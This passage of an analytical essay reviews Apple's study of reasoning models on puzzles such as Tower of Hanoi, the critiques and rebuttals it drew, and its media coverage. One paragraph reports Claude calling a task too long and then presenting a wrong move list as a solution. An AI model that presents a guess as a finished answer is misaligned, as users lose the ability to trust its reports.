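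He also objects that the result is unsurprising. The Hanoi algorithm appears many times in training data, so the pseudocode gave the models no new information. Claude could produce the correct algorithm just before it gave a wrong answer, which supports his objection.

This objection weakens the comparison between prompts with and without the algorithm, but the models still failed when given the algorithm. If they already knew the method, the ordinary Hanoi test largely measured whether they could carry it out, and they failed that test as well. They may also have failed the larger puzzles because they did not attempt to solve them.

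To answer the objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which needs fewer moves and is probably less familiar to the models. The pseudocode again made no meaningful difference. They conclude that the models have a general weakness in carrying out logical steps, and that the Hanoi result does not depend on a memorised algorithm.

Following the two pieces of pseudocode takes very different work, though. The Hanoi version spells out the standard method and applies it to smaller and smaller stacks until only one disk is left. A model that follows it has to keep track of which stacks it is still moving, but never has to choose a move.

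The Checker Jumping version is a trial-and-error search and does not provide a sequence of moves. It goes along the board from left to right, tries each candidate move, and backs up when it gets stuck. It relies on a function called TryMove, which the prompt doesn't define beyond noting that it should check the rules. With two checkers a side, the search makes and takes back six wrong moves before it completes the eight-move solution, and larger boards have more dead ends.

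A method that determines every move does exist. At any point, red and blue each have at most one legal move, so the solver only needs to know which colour goes next. With three checkers a side, the colours take turns in runs of 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 moves, starting with red. With N checkers a side, the runs grow from 1 move to N, stay at N for three runs in total, and shrink back to 1.

Shojaee and colleagues write that a model given the algorithm "only needs to execute the prescribed steps". That is true of the Hanoi test but not of the Checker Jumping test, where the model still had to do the searching that the algorithm was supposed to make unnecessary. The reply therefore does not settle the objection. Settling it would require a test with an unfamiliar puzzle and an algorithm that determines every move.

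*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test, using generated arithmetic procedures in which every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier numbers. The model has nothing to search for and no well-known solution to recall. Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Where models showed their working, the share of steps they completed correctly before their first mistake fell from 89% to 28%. Many failed answers skipped steps or gave no result.

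This supports the Apple team's claim that models can fail at long procedures even when the prompt states every step. However, the average declines gradually and includes many small models, two of which scored close to zero at every length.

A model may also ignore an algorithm it is given. Shojaee and colleagues told the models only that they "can use" the algorithm, and do not report how often the models did. In *TopoBench* (2026), advice on strategy did not significantly improve DeepSeek-V3.2's results on the logic puzzle Bridges, and longer prompts lowered accuracy on the hard cases. The researchers suggest that reasoning models tend to follow their own approach whatever the prompt recommends. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem in their million-move Hanoi run by asking for one move at a time.

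## What the authors said it meant, and whether the results support it

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They say that reasoning at length gives the models an advantage on medium-sized puzzles, and they do not conclude that the models cannot reason.

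The authors never define generalizable reasoning in the main text. The closest they come is asking in the introduction whether the models are capable of it or rely on "different forms of pattern matching". On that reading, a model that has learned a method should be able to apply it to a puzzle of any size, and a model that solves Tower of Hanoi with five disks but not nine has learned something less than the method. The authors also make a narrower claim in the introduction about "problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks", which is closer to what the four puzzles test.

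The authors acknowledge several limits. They call the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" that may not resemble real-world or knowledge-dependent problems. A program can check every move in a puzzle, but much other reasoning can't be checked so exactly. They also had only outside access to most of the models, so they could not examine those models' internals. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own servers, but they report no analysis of its internals either.

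"Fundamental" is the hardest word to defend, because it means that better training or larger models of the same kind would not remove the barrier. The experiments cover one generation of models, and the authors neither varied the training method nor followed a series of models over time. The results can show where those models failed, but not whether later models would fail too.

Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, put the case more strongly in a message to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus quotes Mirzadeh as arguing that, judging by the models' thoughts, "their process is not logical and intelligent", and not that only models have limits. The paper's evidence for the claim about their process comes mainly from the thinking text of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

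### How it became "AI cannot think"

The popular version of the paper's claims was much simpler. In June 2025 Ruben Hassid, who created an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, posted that Apple had proved that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all" and "just memorize patterns really well". VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes the post among the first reactions.

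On 9 June the same phrase appeared in the headline of BGR's *Breakthrough Apple study shows advanced reasoning AI doesn't actually reason at all* (2025), but the article later mentions that reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Ten days later, The Irish Times' *Don't be fooled* (2025) said that AI "can't think" and left out all three regimes. Tangermann, in *Frontier AI Models Are Getting Stumped by a Simple Children's Game*, wrote that the models had failed at "even the simplest of puzzles", although Claude solved five-disk Hanoi nearly every time.

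The middle regime is the most serious omission from the coverage because it contradicts the headline. The reasoning models did better in that regime even when both kinds of model used the same number of tokens, so the long reasoning contributed something that more computing alone did not. The abstract lists all three regimes, so reporters could have found this easily.

Some articles also reported failures by models that Apple never tested. BGR, The Irish Times and Tangermann all include Google's Gemini among the models that failed. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* is more careful and describes all three regimes, but it lists OpenAI's o1 among the models tested. The Apple team mentions Gemini and o1 in the introduction as examples of reasoning models but gives no results for either. Tech Brew also quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School,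 who said the "conclusions are being vastly overstated".

### Does failing to carry out a procedure mean failing to reason?

Marcus gave the most influential defence of a pessimistic reading. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but break down outside it, and he sees the Apple results as another example of this. Claude solved fewer than 80% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight. Yet Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved the puzzle with a program in 1957, and Marcus says that any introductory computer science student should be able to write one.

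In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus argues that failures like these make models hard to trust in practice. A model that solves Hanoi with six disks gives the "illusion of mastery" and then fails with eight. Users cannot know in advance at what size a model will fail, so they have to test every task at every size. Marcus asks why anyone should expect a model that cannot reliably carry out something as basic as Hanoi to get military strategy or molecular biology right.

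Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but he replies that people invented computers to do such work without errors. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine.

The AI researcher Lawrence Chan drew the opposite lesson from human error. He wrote that he almost certainly could not list 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake and would write a program instead. By the paper's logic, he too would lack generalizable reasoning. Chan sees recognizing that a task calls for a program, and then writing it, as part of the intelligence that matters. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes him asking why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT also let it run code.

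The economist Kevin Bryan, quoted in Zvi's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, made a related point. He says that if he had five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper, he would give an approximate answer, and that developers train reasoning models to do the same.

These comparisons show that failing to write out a thousand moves does not prove an inability to reason. They are less of an excuse for how the models failed. A person who runs out of time can say that their answer is a guess, but in the June 2025 rerun, Claude wrote that the task was too long and then presented a wrong move list as its solution. Stopping may have been good judgment, as Chan suggests, but giving the wrong list was not. A shortage of time or patience also does not explain the failures on puzzles with short solutions.

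Marcus has good reason to say that nobody should let such a model run a long procedure unsupervised. His inference from the Tower of Hanoi to molecular biology is weaker, because long tasks and difficult ones can require different abilities. His explanation also doesn't fully fit Hanoi because, as he acknowledges, programs that solve it are available on the web.

River Crossing fits his explanation better. Some of the evidence comes from Chan, who noticed that models did much better with three pairs when he used a familiar name for the puzzle, such as "jealous husbands", instead of describing actors and agents. The rules are the same, so a model that worked from them alone should do equally well either way. Chan gives no counts, but his observation suggests that the models partly relied on a remembered solution.

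Both sides agree that the models made mistakes in carrying out known methods, but they disagree about whether carrying out a method is part of reasoning. Another experiment by Raju and Netrapalli illustrates the dispute. They gave models a list of numbers and asked them to choose the numbers with the largest sum without choosing any two neighbours. From 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, even though the prompt included detailed pseudocode.

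Raju and Netrapalli supplied the pseudocode to rule out a failure of reasoning. They argue that if a model already has the method, its mistakes must be slips in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result. They say a model that fails even when given the method cannot follow logical steps, which they consider part of reasoning. More experiments of this kind won't settle what "reasoning" means. Whether a model makes occasional slips or lacks the method still matters in practice, because checking and repetition can correct only the slips.

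### Asking for a program instead of a move list

Lawsen tried to separate knowing the method from carrying it out. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, which would take about 330,000 tokens to write out. He reports "very high accuracy", with answers of under 5,000 tokens. He does not say how many trials he ran, and says his budget did not allow enough for a strong statistical test.

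A program for this task needs only a few lines:

```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

The number 15 appears only in the last line of the program, and replacing it with 3 or 50 gives a correct program for that many disks. Writing the program is therefore no harder for a large puzzle than for a small one, so Lawsen's test could not detect a collapse as the puzzle grows. It shows that the models could produce a general method, though possibly from memory. It does not test Chan's point about knowing when to write a program, because the prompt told the models to write one.

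Lawsen wrote the comment with Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. He would have listed it as first author if arXiv's rules had allowed it. VentureBeat presented the comment as a new paper in the debate. According to The Decoder, Lawsen had meant it as a joke and was surprised at how many people took it seriously. Kellogg quotes his later account in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*. A researcher had told Lawsen that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about this quality, and Lawsen realised that his "obvious satire" had not been obvious.

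The first version also made a serious error by assuming that a model had to write out the whole move list again at every step. A model doing this would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail, so the limit seemed to explain the collapse. Readers pointed out that the models did not do this, and on Lawsen's corrected estimate the limit no longer explains the collapse.

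In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as an "error-ridden joke". That is too sweeping, because Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable, and the Apple team later removed them.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues say they did not allow programs because they wanted to study how models reason, and standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare the critics to a student who complains about integrating by hand in a mathematics exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands. Marcus had used the same comparison in *Seven replies*.

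The comparison supports forbidding tools, but it fits the scoring less well. A teacher assessing understanding would normally give credit for a correct method with a slip near the end. Apple's simulators scored such an answer the same as one with no method.

The authors also appeal to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, and so appears to understand the language. The Apple team takes this to show that a model could use tools well without understanding the problem. But a model that writes out Hanoi moves from pseudocode is also following a rulebook, so if the argument works, a perfect move list would not show understanding either.

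Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out steps could write complex code. Lawsen's results are a small counterexample, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct program for a puzzle whose moves it could not list, but that program is short and well known. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become useful when no known program exists and a model has to work one out. An unfamiliar puzzle would be a fairer test for both sides, but neither Lawsen nor Shojaee's team had a model write code for one.

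Marcus accepts the programs as evidence and counts them as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as code or logic.

### Whether the barrier lasted

Five months after the Apple paper, Meyerson and colleagues reported their error-free run of 20-disk Hanoi. Almost all of the run's reliability over a million moves came from the system around the language model. If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, its chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without error is less than 1 in 10^455 without voting. Requiring each answer to lead by three votes raises the chance to about 99.9%. At one error in a hundred, a three-vote lead succeeds only about 34% of the time, but a four-vote lead succeeds about 99% of the time.

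Meyerson and colleagues also take the division into single moves as given, and leave open how a system could find it on its own. They make a new request for each move because they expect a model to become less reliable as its earlier output accumulates.

Voting cannot correct the repeated errors that Pushkin and Abbé found in Checker Jumping, so the million-move run shows how to get past the barrier in one puzzle. It does not show that a model can do so alone. Meyerson and colleagues treat the Apple result as evidence of a real limit on reliability and leave the question of whether the models are "really 'thinking'" to philosophers.

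There is less evidence on newer models working alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, one of which is Hanoi. It describes a sharp collapse on Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of. Those two models date from 2025, and no one appears to have published a test of models released in 2026 on the Apple puzzles.

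The *Lost in Context* tests allow a rough comparison over time. At eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41%, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better but still failed almost half the time. The 41% is far above the near-zero score that the Apple team reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the same size. The two groups used different prompts and answer formats, so the point of collapse seems to depend partly on how researchers pose the puzzle.

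Results in mathematics are much stronger evidence against the popular reading. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. AI produced more new mathematics in the autumn. In June 2025 Marcus approvingly quoted a software engineer's description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems". That description no longer holds, because an open problem has no published solution to memorise.

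These successes are also evidence against a general barrier to reasoning, but they don't show that a model can write out a thousand Hanoi moves unaided. Research mathematics requires a model to find a method, while writing out the standard Hanoi solution only requires following a known one. Unlike a move list, a proof also lets its author prove an intermediate result once and cite it wherever needed, or go back and repair a faulty step.
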